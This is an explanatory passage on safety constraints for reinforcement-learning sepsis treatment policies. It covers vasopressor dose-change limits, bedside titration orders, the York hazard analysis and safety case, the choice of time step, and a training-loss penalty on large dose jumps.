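# Safety constraints for reinforcement-learning treatment policies: gradual dosing rules and health markers as design requirements

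## Sepsis treatment as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions, using the rewards that followed earlier decisions to learn which one to make in each situation. Applied to hospital records, it can produce a treatment policy, a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a recommended treatment. Its main use in intensive care has been drug dosing. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of which dealt with doses. A safety constraint on a treatment policy is a requirement that its recommendations must meet regardless of their expected reward, such as a limit on how much a dose may change between consecutive decisions. Most work on such constraints concerns sepsis.

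### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) cites an estimate that sepsis plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide. Blood vessels widen, fluid leaks out of them, and blood pressure falls until the organs get too little oxygen. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure stays dangerously low even after the patient receives fluids.

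Besides antibiotics and removal of the source of infection, clinicians treat sepsis mainly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The fluids replace lost volume, and the vasopressors counteract the widening of blood vessels (*Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Norepinephrine is the usual first choice of vasopressor. A pump delivers it continuously, and clinicians state the dose in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

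Three measurements recur throughout the research:

- Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. The international guideline of 2021 sets an initial target of 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), as *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports.
- Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen.
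- The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) adds up points for failing organs, so higher is worse. Researchers usually count a patient as septic when there is a suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2.

The guideline gives a target pressure but leaves open how much fluid to give, which vasopressor to choose and how to adjust the dose. Trials have not settled these questions either. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent randomised trials found no difference in mortality between restrictive and liberal use of fluids after the first resuscitation. This uncertainty is the main reason for turning to reinforcement learning. Supervised learning needs examples labelled with the right answer, and nobody can label the right dose. Reinforcement learning can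 instead learn from whether the patient lived, which the records show.

### Hospital records as training data

A program can learn a board game by trying millions of bad moves, but trying bad treatments would harm patients. Researchers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from existing records without trying treatments on patients.

A drawback of learning from patient records is that they contain only what clinicians chose to do. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard algorithm that, when run on sepsis records, tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. This makes little clinical sense. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, and the records held no comparable patients who went untreated. The algorithm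 therefore rated an option with almost no data above one with a known poor outcome.

The usual data source is MIMIC-III, a database of more than forty thousand intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012, which researchers can use on request. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) used 17,898 of its patients with sepsis, of whom 2,315 died in hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour windows, from at most 24 hours before the diagnosis to 48 hours after onset. They averaged or summed repeated readings of the same quantity within a window, which left 48 numbers per window to describe the patient.

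They described the treatment in each window by the total fluid given and the highest vasopressor dose reached. For each of the two, "none" forms level 0, and the doses above zero fall into four groups of equal size, levels 1 to 4. Five fluid levels times five vasopressor levels make 25 possible actions. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, a study from the University of York, give the vasopressor doses behind the levels, in micrograms per kilogram per minute of norepinephrine or its equivalent:

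| Vasopressor level | Median dose | Lowest to highest dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no drug given |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 to 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.08 to 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.201 to 0.449 |
| 4 | 0.786 | 0.45 to 1.005 |

The dose levels are uneven. If each level stands for its median dose, the step from level 0 to level 1 adds 0.04, while the step from level 3 to level 4 adds 0.516. The four-hour windows are also coarse. A nurse may raise the dose in many small steps within one window, but the data keep only the highest dose, so some apparent jumps between windows may have been gradual increases. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* still uses the same five-by-five arrangement for patients in surgery.

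This line of work goes back at least to a 2016 workshop paper by Matthieu Komorowski and three co-authors, on which Raghu and colleagues built. It became prominent with *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), in which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a system that learns fluid and vasopressor doses from intensive-care records. They estimated that its choices had a higher value on average than those of human clinicians, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its advice. The mortality finding is a correlation in old records, and in 2026 Nguyen and colleagues still describe most of the data on such methods as retrospective.

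### One patient, three decisions

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers write the treatment problem as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

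Take an invented patient whose whole treatment consists of three decisions.

| Time | State | Action | Reward that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | pressure 58, lactate 4.2, SOFA 8 | fluid level 4, no vasopressor | 0 |
| 12:00 | pressure 60, lactate 3.9, SOFA 8 | fluid level 2, vasopressor 0.04 | 0 |
| 16:00 | pressure 64, lactate 2.8, SOFA 7 | fluid level 1, vasopressor 0.135 | +15 (survives) |

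The state is the patient's condition as the computer has it, here three numbers and in practice nearly fifty. The action is the pair of doses for the next four hours. Transitions correspond to what a doctor would call prognosis: with the same fluids at 08:00, another patient in the same state might have had a pressure of 66 by noon, or might have died. The reward is a number that marks how desirable the result of an action is. In this example survival earns +15, death would earn −15, and everything before the end earns nothing. (Raghu and colleagues use the same two final values and add small rewards along the way for changes in SOFA and lactate.)

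A policy, usually written π, assigns an action to every state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol that can account for more detail about the individual patient. The clinician policy consists of the doses clinicians gave, as recorded in the data. The three actions in the table are a very small part of such a policy.

Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

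return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, the return from 08:00 is 0 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 15, or about 14.7. With γ = 0.5 it would be 3.75, and the next few hours would count far more than survival at the end. The AI Clinician used 0.99. Choudhary and colleagues set γ to 1 in their benchmark, a simulated intensive-care unit for comparing algorithms, so that a later survival counts as much as an early one. With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected return then equals the probability of survival. In that simulation, random actions reach 0.78 and the best possible policy reaches 0.88. These figures describe the simulator, which its makers warn against using to guide care.

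### Q-learning and the double deep Q-network

Most of the sepsis studies find a good policy from rows like these by estimating Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the estimated total future reward of taking that action and then following the policy. Once the Q-values are good, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Q-learning estimates values that satisfy a consistency condition, in which the value of an action equals the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The algorithm takes one recorded step (state, action, reward, next state), computes this sum as a target, and moves its current estimate part of the way towards it. Repeating this update over all the records carries the final reward of +15 or −15 back from the last decision of a stay to the first.

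When there are few states, a table can store the Q-values. The AI Clinician used a table, sorting patients into roughly 750 states. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the patient's measurements as input and outputs a Q-value for each of the 25 actions. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target.

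The target tends to be too high because it uses the highest of several estimates, each of which contains some error. If five doses are equally good but their estimates scatter at random around the true value, the highest estimate will usually exceed that value. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that the inflated value then raises the estimates for earlier states.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proposed a small repair in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). A deep Q-network already comes with a second network, the target network, which is a periodic copy of the one in training (the online network). Their double deep Q-network lets the online network select the next action and lets the target network supply its value:

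target = r + γ Q(s′, a\*; θ⁻), where a\* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a; θ)

Here θ and θ⁻ are the parameters of the online and target networks, respectively. An action's value is now inflated only if both networks overestimate it.

One update for the invented patient shows the difference. The recorded step runs from 08:00 to 12:00, with reward 0. Suppose that for the 12:00 state the two networks currently give these values (five of the 25 actions, all at fluid level 2, and assume the other twenty score lower):

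| Vasopressor dose at 12:00 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.135 | 0.27 | 0.786 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online network | 8.1 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Target network | 8.3 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

The online network gives its highest value to the 0.786 dose. The target network's value for that dose is 8.8, so the target is 0 + 0.99 × 8.8 = 8.71. A plain deep Q-network would have used the target network's own maximum, 9.5, giving a target of 9.41. If the current estimate for the 08:00 action is 8.0, the error is 0.71 instead of 1.41, so training raises the estimate by less. This only partly corrects the overestimation, because the target network is an older copy of the online network and shares many of its errors.

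### Why nothing keeps the doses gradual

The numbers for 12:00 show a second problem, which double Q-learning does not address. The patient was receiving no vasopressor until then, and the clinician in the record started with 0.04. If training stopped here, the policy would go from zero to the top level, 0.786, in a single step. It would choose that dose because it has the highest value in the online network, although the value is only 0.2 higher than that of a dose about a sixth as large.

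Jia and colleagues (2020) attribute such jumps to choosing the best action for the current state alone, and warn that they can be dangerous to some patients. The reward doesn't discourage these jumps, because it depends on survival, and in some versions on SOFA and lactate, but not on the dose. Two treatments that take a patient through the same states earn the same return, whether the dose rose gradually or suddenly. The network's 25 outputs are also separate numbers, with no built-in indication that dose level 4 is further from level 0 than level 1 is.

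The model of Raghu and colleagues does not include the previous vasopressor dose among its patient measurements, so it makes the same recommendation for two patients with identical readings, even if one is receiving a dose of 0.27 and the other is receiving none.

In principle, if a sudden dose increase causes a dangerous heart rhythm and the patient dies, the −15 penalty is reflected in the Q-value. But clinicians mostly avoid large jumps, so the records hold few examples to learn from. A model whose inputs omit the previous dose also cannot distinguish the harm of a high dose from the harm of reaching it too fast.

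The previous dose can be included in the state, so the Markov assumption does not prevent a model from using it. Gottesman and colleagues say that whether the last dose is enough, or the state also needs the cumulative dose or every administration, depends on the clinical problem. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this information alone does not prevent abrupt dose changes, since a model can have it without any incentive to stay near the previous dose. The state included the vasopressors a patient had received, but the learned policy still made jumps of more than 0.75 in 35% of test patients, against 3% for clinicians.

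A designer who wants gradual dosing therefore has to specify it, which involves two design choices. The first is which doses and changes of dose the policy may use, whatever their estimated value. The second is whether to reward survival alone or also health markers along the way, such as blood pressure, lactate and the SOFA score. Neither choice settles the other, since a policy may keep every dose change small while optimizing for a poor goal, or optimize for survival through dose changes that no clinician would make.

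## From bedside titration practice to a written dose-change limit

### Why clinicians change vasopressor doses gradually

Intensive-care staff titrate vasopressors, adjusting the dose in small steps and watching how the patient responds to each one. Norepinephrine suits this method because it acts and wears off within minutes. Pfizer's *LEVOPHED Injection*, the product label for a brand of the drug, gives a mean half-life of about 2.4 minutes, so about 6% of the original concentration remains ten minutes after the infusion stops. When an infusion starts, the concentration levels off in about five minutes, so a nurse who waits that long sees nearly the full effect.

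The same speed makes abrupt changes risky. The effect on blood pressure ends within one or two minutes of stopping the infusion. Pfizer warns that a sudden stop can cause marked hypotension (very low blood pressure) and tells clinicians to reduce the rate gradually while giving fluids. Too much norepinephrine can cause severe hypertension, and the drug can also disturb the heart rhythm, particularly in patients short of oxygen. Jia and colleagues (2021) add stroke, kidney failure and heart attack as possible results of a sharp drop in dose, and stroke, raised pressure inside the skull and fluid in the lungs as possible results of a sharp rise.

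Jia and colleagues applied their 2020 constraint only to vasopressors because abrupt changes in intravenous fluids, which have a half-life of hours, are less risky. They also cite a trial in patients recovering from septic shock who were receiving both norepinephrine and a second vasopressor, vasopressin. Hypotension seemed to be more common when clinicians tapered the norepinephrine first, and the difference was large enough to end the trial early. Which drug clinicians reduce first can therefore matter, as well as how quickly they reduce it. The sepsis models cannot represent that choice because they convert all vasopressors into one norepinephrine-equivalent dose.

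### What a titration order contains

A nurse usually makes the adjustments, following an order from a doctor. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of hospitals in the United States, requires such an order to state:

- the drug and the route
- the starting rate
- the increment by which the nurse may raise or lower the rate
- how often the nurse may do so
- the maximum rate
- an objective goal, such as a target blood pressure, which may stand in a separate order.

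The blood pressure target has the best evidence behind it. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) keep the initial target for mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg, with moderate certainty of evidence. For patients aged 65 or older, the guideline panel suggests 60 to 65 mmHg, with low certainty. Because clinicians cannot hold blood pressure at exactly 65 mmHg, the panel accepts a range of about 5 mmHg around the target. *LEVOPHED (norepinephrine bitartrate) injection, for intravenous use* (2024), a copy of a US label with older instructions, instead gives a usual target of 80 to 100 mmHg for systolic pressure, the peak pressure of each heartbeat.

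The increments come from local documents. Two state the whole rule for norepinephrine in micrograms per kilogram per minute, the unit used in the sepsis studies: the *Norepinephrine 8mg Infusion Dosing Chart* for ambulance crews in Maine and a dosing sheet from Southern Health, a Canadian health authority.

| Part of the order | Maine chart | Southern Health sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Starting dose | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
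| Increment | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Interval | 3 to 5 minutes | 3 to 15 minutes |
| Maximum | usually 0.6, never above 3 | 2 |

Under the Maine chart, a crew treating a patient with a pressure of 58 starts the dose at 0.03. If the pressure is still too low three to five minutes later, they raise the dose to 0.06, then to 0.09, continuing in equal steps until the patient reaches the target. Reaching the usual maximum of 0.6 takes 19 increases, or 57 to 95 minutes.

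Under the Canadian sheet, a much wider range of speeds counts as gradual titration within the same order. A nurse who uses the highest starting dose, the largest increment and the shortest interval reaches 0.786, the median of the top dose level in the sepsis data, in 42 minutes. With the lowest starting dose, the smallest increment and the longest interval, reaching that dose takes nine hours and 45 minutes.

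This spread reflects how little evidence supports any particular increment. SCCM's vasopressor recommendations contain no increment or interval. Pfizer gives a starting dose of 8 to 12 micrograms per minute and a typical maintenance dose of 2 to 4, but no step size or maximum. Hospitals also revise their own numbers. In Houston Methodist's *Titratable Medication Orders Changes in Epic*, the permitted change for phenylephrine, another vasopressor, went from 5–10 micrograms per minute every five minutes to 10–50 within ten minutes. Pharmacology strongly supports changing doses gradually, but the choice of 0.03 over 0.05 seems to rest mostly on local custom.

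Clinicians also disagree about how strictly an order should bind the nurse. Baker, Campbell and Petrovic, in *Proper Titration Orders Are Essential for Patient Safety*, defend detailed orders, arguing that missing or ignored titration limits are the most frequent type of error with these infusions. Chechel, McLean and colleagues (2022), in *What the Joint Commission Medication Management Titration Standards Mean to Quality Care*, reply that nurses have long used their own judgement to titrate towards a measurable goal, and that evidence for changing this practice is lacking. A survey of nurses, summarised in AONL's *Study: Joint Commission titration standards introduce patient safety concerns*, led researchers to conclude that the stricter standards themselves cause harm, partly by creating moral dilemmas for nurses.

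In 2021, the Joint Commission clarified its requirements to allow leeway with rapidly titrated drugs, according to *Expectations for Implementing Medication Titration Orders* from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN). One form of leeway is block charting, in which a nurse documents a period of treatment as a whole. The Joint Commission then requires the starting, ending and maximum rates for the period, among other things, but not every change in between. A policy trained on such charts could not learn how gradually the nurse had changed the dose, however short its time steps.

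Hospital protocols contain exceptions too. University Hospital at Downstate's *Standard Adult Continuous IV Drip Chart* (2026) instructs nurses giving dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, to start with the smallest increment and the longest interval, but allows an adjustment if the patient does not reach the goal. Augusta University's *Adult Critical Care Intravenous Infusions Titration Protocol* permits epinephrine steps of 0.02 every two minutes and has a separate instruction for sudden, life-threatening changes. UW Health's *Intensive Care Adult Vasoactive Continuous Infusion Titration* instructs nurses to use the lowest effective dose. If they reach the maximum, they call the prescriber, who may order a higher dose outside the protocol.

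### The York hazard analysis

A titration order is an instruction to a nurse, but a learned policy needs requirements that engineers can build into it and test. In 2021, Jia and colleagues derived such requirements by first asking how a recommendation could harm a patient during ordinary care.

The York team began with a clinical workflow. Staff screen a patient for sepsis using an early warning score and a list of red flags. If the patient needs fluids or vasopressors, a doctor first writes down the doses they would give. The doctor then sees the model's recommendation, makes the final decision and passes it to a nurse, who gives the drugs. Most advisory systems show their advice first, but the team reversed the order so that a later trial could measure how much the model changes doctors' decisions, including through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough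 scrutiny.

The team then applied SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a method adapted from safety studies of chemical plants. Analysts take each flow of information or material through a system and ask what would happen if it deviated from the intention. Five guidewords prompt them: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers worked through the delivery of vasopressors and found six hazards:

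- no vasopressor given (omission)
- an unnecessary vasopressor given (commission)
- the wrong vasopressor given (incorrect)
- a wrong single dose given (incorrect)
- a sudden change between two consecutive doses (incorrect)
- a delay in giving the vasopressor (late).

They left out "early" because researchers still disagree about whether starting vasopressors earlier helps. Sudden dose changes have their own entry because the step between two acceptable doses can be dangerous, and a check on single doses would miss it.

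The team looked for the causes of the sudden change by working backwards from the nurse's pump through every earlier activity. They listed 19 causes, which fall into four groups by where they arise.

| Where the cause arises | Causes, with the team's numbering |
|---|---|
| Giving the drug | 1 kinked line; 2 pump failure; 3 line not connected to the patient; 4 no drug in the syringe or bag, only saline; 5 nurse prepares the wrong dose; 6 nurse titrates inappropriately |
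| Doctor's final decision | 7 doctor does not check the current dose; 8 doctor's own first recommendation contains a sharp change; 9 doctor accepts a sharp change from the model |
| Design of the model | 10 insufficient state features; 11 coarse reward function; 12 unsuitable cost function; 13 poorly chosen training settings; 14 unsuitable training data |
| Data entering the model | 15 corrupted data; 16 another patient's features; 17 wrong values, for example through a mix-up of units; 18 test results for another patient; 19 incorrect test results |

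Only five of the 19 causes, numbers 10 to 14, concern the design of the model, and the team derived the model's requirements from these. A patient could therefore still receive a sharp dose change in many ways, even if the policy never recommended one. The team assigned causes 15 to 19 to the design of the user interface and set aside cause 8, in which the doctor makes the sharp change.

| Requirement | Cause | How the first version of the model addressed it |
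|---|---|---|
| R0: sudden changes in recommended dose close to clinician practice | the model's contribution to cause 9 | through R1 to R5 |
| R1: state features sufficient to control sudden changes | 10 | 47 features, including fluids and vasopressors received |
| R2: a reward that recognises the desired clinical outcome | 11 | 90-day survival, with SOFA and lactate along the way |
| R3: a cost function that penalises hazardous behaviour | 12 | the standard training loss and a penalty on extreme Q-values |
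| R4: training settings optimised on validation data | 13 | manual tuning |
| R5: patients selected by recognised criteria | 14 | the Sepsis-3 definition |

R1 makes dosing history a design requirement, and R2 does the same for health markers. The team met R2 by rewarding changes in SOFA and lactate as well as survival. R3 concerns the cost function, the quantity that training minimises. It lets a designer penalise a jump in dose even though the reward does not account for it.

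The first version appeared to meet R1 to R5 but failed R0, with large jumps in 35% of test patients. To strengthen R1, the team expanded the state to include the change from the previous dose. To strengthen R3, they added a penalty on jumps of more than 0.75. The wording of both requirements stayed the same, so what counted as a "sufficient" state or an "appropriate" cost function became clear only after someone measured the doses.

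Such a measurement can test R0, but R0 sets no numerical limit. After retraining, the rate was 8% of patients, compared with 3% for clinicians, and the team judged this close enough. Another assessor could disagree, since the rate was still more than twice that of clinicians. A stricter wording would set the acceptable rate before training. R0 also uses clinicians' habits as its standard, which is reasonable where evidence is thin, but would count against a policy even when there was a good reason for its faster dose changes.

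### The bow-tie diagram and the safety case

Each requirement controls one cause, so the York team used bow-tie diagrams to show how all the controls fit together. A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left, and its consequences on the right. Barriers sit on the lines that connect the threats and consequences to the event.

The team drew two diagrams. In one, the central event is that the model recommends a sharp change in dose, and the threats are causes 10 to 14. For instance, the threat of an unsuitable cost function has three controls, two in the model's design and one in its evaluation. In the other diagram, the central event is that the patient receives a sudden change of dose. The threats there include the model's bad recommendation, a kinked line and the other causes. Barriers against these threats include the pump's alarm and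 the nurse's habit of going back to the doctor with a concern.

The barrier meant to help doctors judge the model's advice looks weaker than the rest. Jia and colleagues trained a simpler model to show which measurements the retrained policy relied on most. The SOFA score came first, as it did for clinicians, followed by other clinically sensible measurements. For this analysis, however, they reduced every dose to either some vasopressor or none. The result can therefore help doctors judge whether the policy starts the drug for sensible reasons, but not whether a recommended dose change is too large.

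The analysis ends with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its top claim is that the risk of delivering fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment is controlled. The team chose "controlled" because nobody can eliminate the risk in patients this ill. They split the claim into smaller ones until each rested on a piece of evidence, such as the comparison of jump rates or the definition of the patient group. Only the branch for sudden vasopressor changes is complete. The team marked the other five vasopressor hazards and all fluid treatment as still to be developed, so the argument does not yet support a claim about more than one hazard.

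In England, a safety case is also a regulatory requirement. When Jia and colleagues wrote in 2021, two NHS clinical safety standards required one for health IT systems: DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Jia and colleagues objected that the standards assume conventionally written software, whereas a learned policy contains no explicit rules to inspect. The York system only advises a doctor, but a pump that changed the dose by itself would be a closed-loop device, for which the US Food and Drug Administration issued separate guidance in 2023.

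### Writing the limit as a formula

R0 leaves open which changes count as sudden. A dose-change limit settles this with a bound on how far a dose may move between two consecutive decisions. If dₜ is the dose that the policy recommends at decision t and dₜ₋₁ is the previous dose, the simplest limit is

|dₜ − dₜ₋₁| ≤ δ

where δ is the largest permitted change. In the York studies δ is 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute and decisions are four hours apart. The previous dose should be the one the patient is actually receiving. If a doctor has rejected the last recommendation, a limit measured from that recommendation would permit the wrong range of doses.

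The York bound is very permissive and rules out only the most extreme dose changes. The model treats every dose as the median of its level, so only a move between no drug and the top level, a change of 0.786, exceeds the limit of 0.75. The limit narrowly allows a move from level 1 to level 4, which changes the dose by 0.746. It also allows stopping the drug outright from level 3, a drop of 0.27, although Pfizer warns against this kind of abrupt withdrawal. Jia and colleagues justified the threshold in 2020 by noting that doses above 0.5 already count as high and that clinicians rarely go above 1.0. A change of 0.786 is therefore plainly dangerous.

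A more general version has separate bounds for increases and decreases, and scales both with time:

−δ↓ × h ≤ dₜ − dₜ₋₁ ≤ δ↑ × h, unless an emergency condition holds

Here h is the number of hours since the last decision, and δ↓ and δ↑ are the largest permitted decrease and increase per hour. Each part of the formula reflects a clinical choice.

The bounds above are absolute amounts, whereas a relative limit would restrict the change to a percentage of the current dose. With a 50% limit, a patient on 0.6 could go up to 0.9, but a patient on 0.04 could only go up to 0.06. A patient on no drug could never start, because any percentage of zero is zero. A designer who wants proportional steps can set the limit at a fixed amount or a percentage of the current dose, whichever is larger. The Maine and Southern Health orders both use fixed amounts.

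Sharp dose decreases and sharp increases harm patients in different ways, so the limits on them need not be equal. The risk of withdrawal calls for a tight limit on decreases. But Pfizer instructs clinicians to stop the infusion after an overdose until the patient is stable, which a rigid limit on decreases would prevent.

A dose-change limit can be set per decision or per hour. When decisions are four hours apart, a limit of 0.75 per decision allows an average change of about 0.19 an hour. If the system moved to hourly decisions and kept the same limit, it would allow a total change of 3.0 in four hours, about three times the highest dose in the sepsis data. Setting the limit per hour avoids this problem.

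However, a bedside order that allows an increment of 0.03 every five minutes permits an increase of 0.36 an hour, or 1.44 over four hours. The highest dose in the data is 1.005, so this limit would never restrict a policy that decides every four hours. A nurse following the Maine chart could carry out almost any change the policy can recommend while still adjusting the dose in small steps.

The York limit therefore differs from bedside titration. It restricts how much the recommended dose may change over hours, whereas titration governs how a nurse reaches a dose over minutes. A recommendation to go from no drug to 0.786 is dangerous if someone sets the pump to that rate at once, but less so if a nurse raises the rate gradually and stops when the pressure reaches 65. In the York workflow, nurses do make such adjustments within general instructions from doctors. The argument for also limiting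 the recommended change is that 0.786 is an extreme dose for a patient who has just been managing without the drug. For a person weighing 80 kilograms, it is 63 micrograms per minute, roughly sixteen times the upper end of Pfizer's typical maintenance dose.

Hospital protocols allow for sudden deterioration, and a written dose-change limit can do the same by including an exception, for example when mean arterial pressure falls below a threshold. The threshold is hard to choose. At 65 mmHg, the exception would apply to nearly every patient who needs more vasopressor, so the limit on dose increases would rarely take effect. Lowering the threshold to 45 mmHg would delay faster dose increases for some patients until they were close to collapse.

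A designer must also decide what the system does once the exception applies. It could let the policy recommend any dose, but the policy would then be least constrained with the sickest patients, for whom old records are the least reliable guide. It could instead withhold its recommendation and call a clinician, much as UW Health requires of a nurse who reaches the maximum dose. Calling a clinician seems safer wherever one is available.

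### The four-hour clock

The sepsis models use five dose levels, so an obvious way to enforce gradual dosing is to let the vasopressor dose change by at most one level per decision. This rule is easy to state and check, but it could harm the patients it is meant to protect.

Suppose a patient is receiving no vasopressor at 08:00 and then deteriorates quickly. The policy can raise its recommendation by only one level every four hours, so it would not reach the top level, level 4, until midnight, 16 hours later. A nurse could cover the same range in 42 minutes under the fastest reading of the Southern Health order. A doctor can overrule advice that is too slow, but a doctor prone to automation bias may not, and in a closed-loop system no person would be making the decision.

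Because the levels are unevenly spaced, the rule also forbids a move from level 0 to level 2, which adds 0.135, but permits a move from level 3 to level 4, which adds 0.516. It therefore limits dose increases at the start of treatment, when a patient may need help soonest, more strictly than the largest single step on the scale.

Much of the difficulty comes from the four-hour window, which is much longer than the cycle nurses work on. On the *Peripheral noradrenaline patient observation chart* (Simpson, Halliwell-Pickard and colleagues, 2023), a form from an English hospital, staff record blood pressure and infusion rate every five minutes while the mean pressure is below 65, and every 15 minutes once it is higher. At the faster pace, they take 48 readings for each decision a sepsis model makes. Under the one-level rule, two-hour steps would cut the climb to the top level from 16 hours to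 eight, and one-hour steps would cut it to four.

Until recently, few researchers had examined the choice of time step. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. They trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, keeping the rest of the method as similar as possible. The boundaries between vasopressor levels were the same for every step length, and those between fluid levels scaled with the length of the step. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death.

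Comparing the policies was harder than training them, because a policy that decides every hour produces a different kind of record from one that decides every eight hours. Sun and Tang solved this by converting each policy's actions to the time step of the test data. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated its recommendation for four hours. When they tested a one-hour policy on four-hour data, they applied its first recommendation to the whole window, since the data held no separate measurements for the later hours.

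They then estimated each policy's value from the records, giving more weight to patients whose doctors had acted as the policy would have. A value of 95 corresponds roughly to an estimated survival of 95%. The clinicians' value was 94.09. The numbers in brackets are effective sample sizes, which indicate how many patients' worth of data each estimate is based on.

| Step length of the policy | Value on one-hour data | Value on four-hour data |
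|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 94.9 (163) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 94.9 (163) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 94.9 (162) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 94.4 (144) |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies with steps of one or two hours performed best and most consistently overall. The four-hour policy has the highest single value, but its effective sample size of 26 makes that figure less reliable. The advantage of shorter steps is modest. On one-hour data, the 95% interval for the one-hour policy (93.5 to 97.9) overlaps widely with that for the eight-hour policy (91.6 to 96.4).

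The results in the table also depend on one version of the training method, which used a fixed estimate of how clinicians behave. When a neural network learned that estimate during training, the ranking changed and more of the values were based on very few patients. The four-hour column is also limited as a test of short steps because it uses only the first decision of a one-hour policy in each window. It therefore gives the policy no credit for reacting in the second or third hour, which is the main clinical reason for wanting shorter steps.

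The study did not impose a dose-change limit or count large jumps, so it does not establish whether shorter steps make dosing more gradual. Sun and Tang do note that the learned policies distributed their doses very differently from clinicians. The study also shows that shorter steps leave less evidence for evaluating a policy. The effective sample for the one-hour policy fell from 341 patients on eight-hour data to 48 on one-hour data, because each extra decision is another point where the policy can differ from what the doctor did. A designer who shortens the steps so that a dose limit no longer delays rescue will have less evidence from old records that the resulting policy is any good.

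## Penalising large dose changes during training

A dose-change limit takes effect only when someone builds it into a policy's training or into the system that runs the policy. The mildest way to do this is to add a penalty term, which discourages large dose changes without forbidding them. Jia and colleagues added one to the training loss in 2020, and a team with some of the same members added one to the reward in 2022.

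### The York experiment

Jia and colleagues made few changes to the double deep Q-network of Raghu and colleagues. They rewarded survival to 90 days instead of survival to discharge, because some patients who are unlikely to live choose to go home. They also dropped the count of time steps from the state, since doctors do not stop treating a patient just because treatment has lasted a long time. They kept the four-hour windows. In *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, Jia (2021) accepts that no time step is the right one. She uses four hours because a dose can change within that time and because it allows direct comparison with the earlier model.

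The team trained on 20,938 patients, tuned the settings on 2,149 and tested on 2,160. For each test patient, they found the largest change between consecutive vasopressor doses, then counted the patients whose largest change reached 0.786, the only possible change above the 0.75 limit. They produced the modified policy by retraining with the change from the previous dose as an extra input and the penalty in the loss.

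| | Clinicians | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a large jump | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

(In their 2021 paper, Jia and colleagues give 60 patients for the clinicians instead of 57, without explaining the difference. Both figures round to 3%.)

The first row gives the violation rate per patient, so a patient with five jumps counts once. A full 72-hour record has 18 windows and therefore 17 dose changes. If every record were that long and jumps occurred independently, 8% of patients would correspond to about one jump per 200 decisions. Real jumps probably cluster in the sickest patients, but the calculation shows how much lower the rate is when the same behaviour is measured per decision.

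The modified policy recommends vasopressors less often than the original, which could reduce jumps by itself, since a policy that never recommended them would make none. Lower use is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because time on vasopressors fell by 37% while the number of patients with a jump fell by 77.5%. The modified policy still uses more vasopressor than the clinicians did. Carey, McInerney and colleagues, who rebuilt the York model, note in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment* (2022) that ordinary practice has moved in the same direction since the records ended in 2012.

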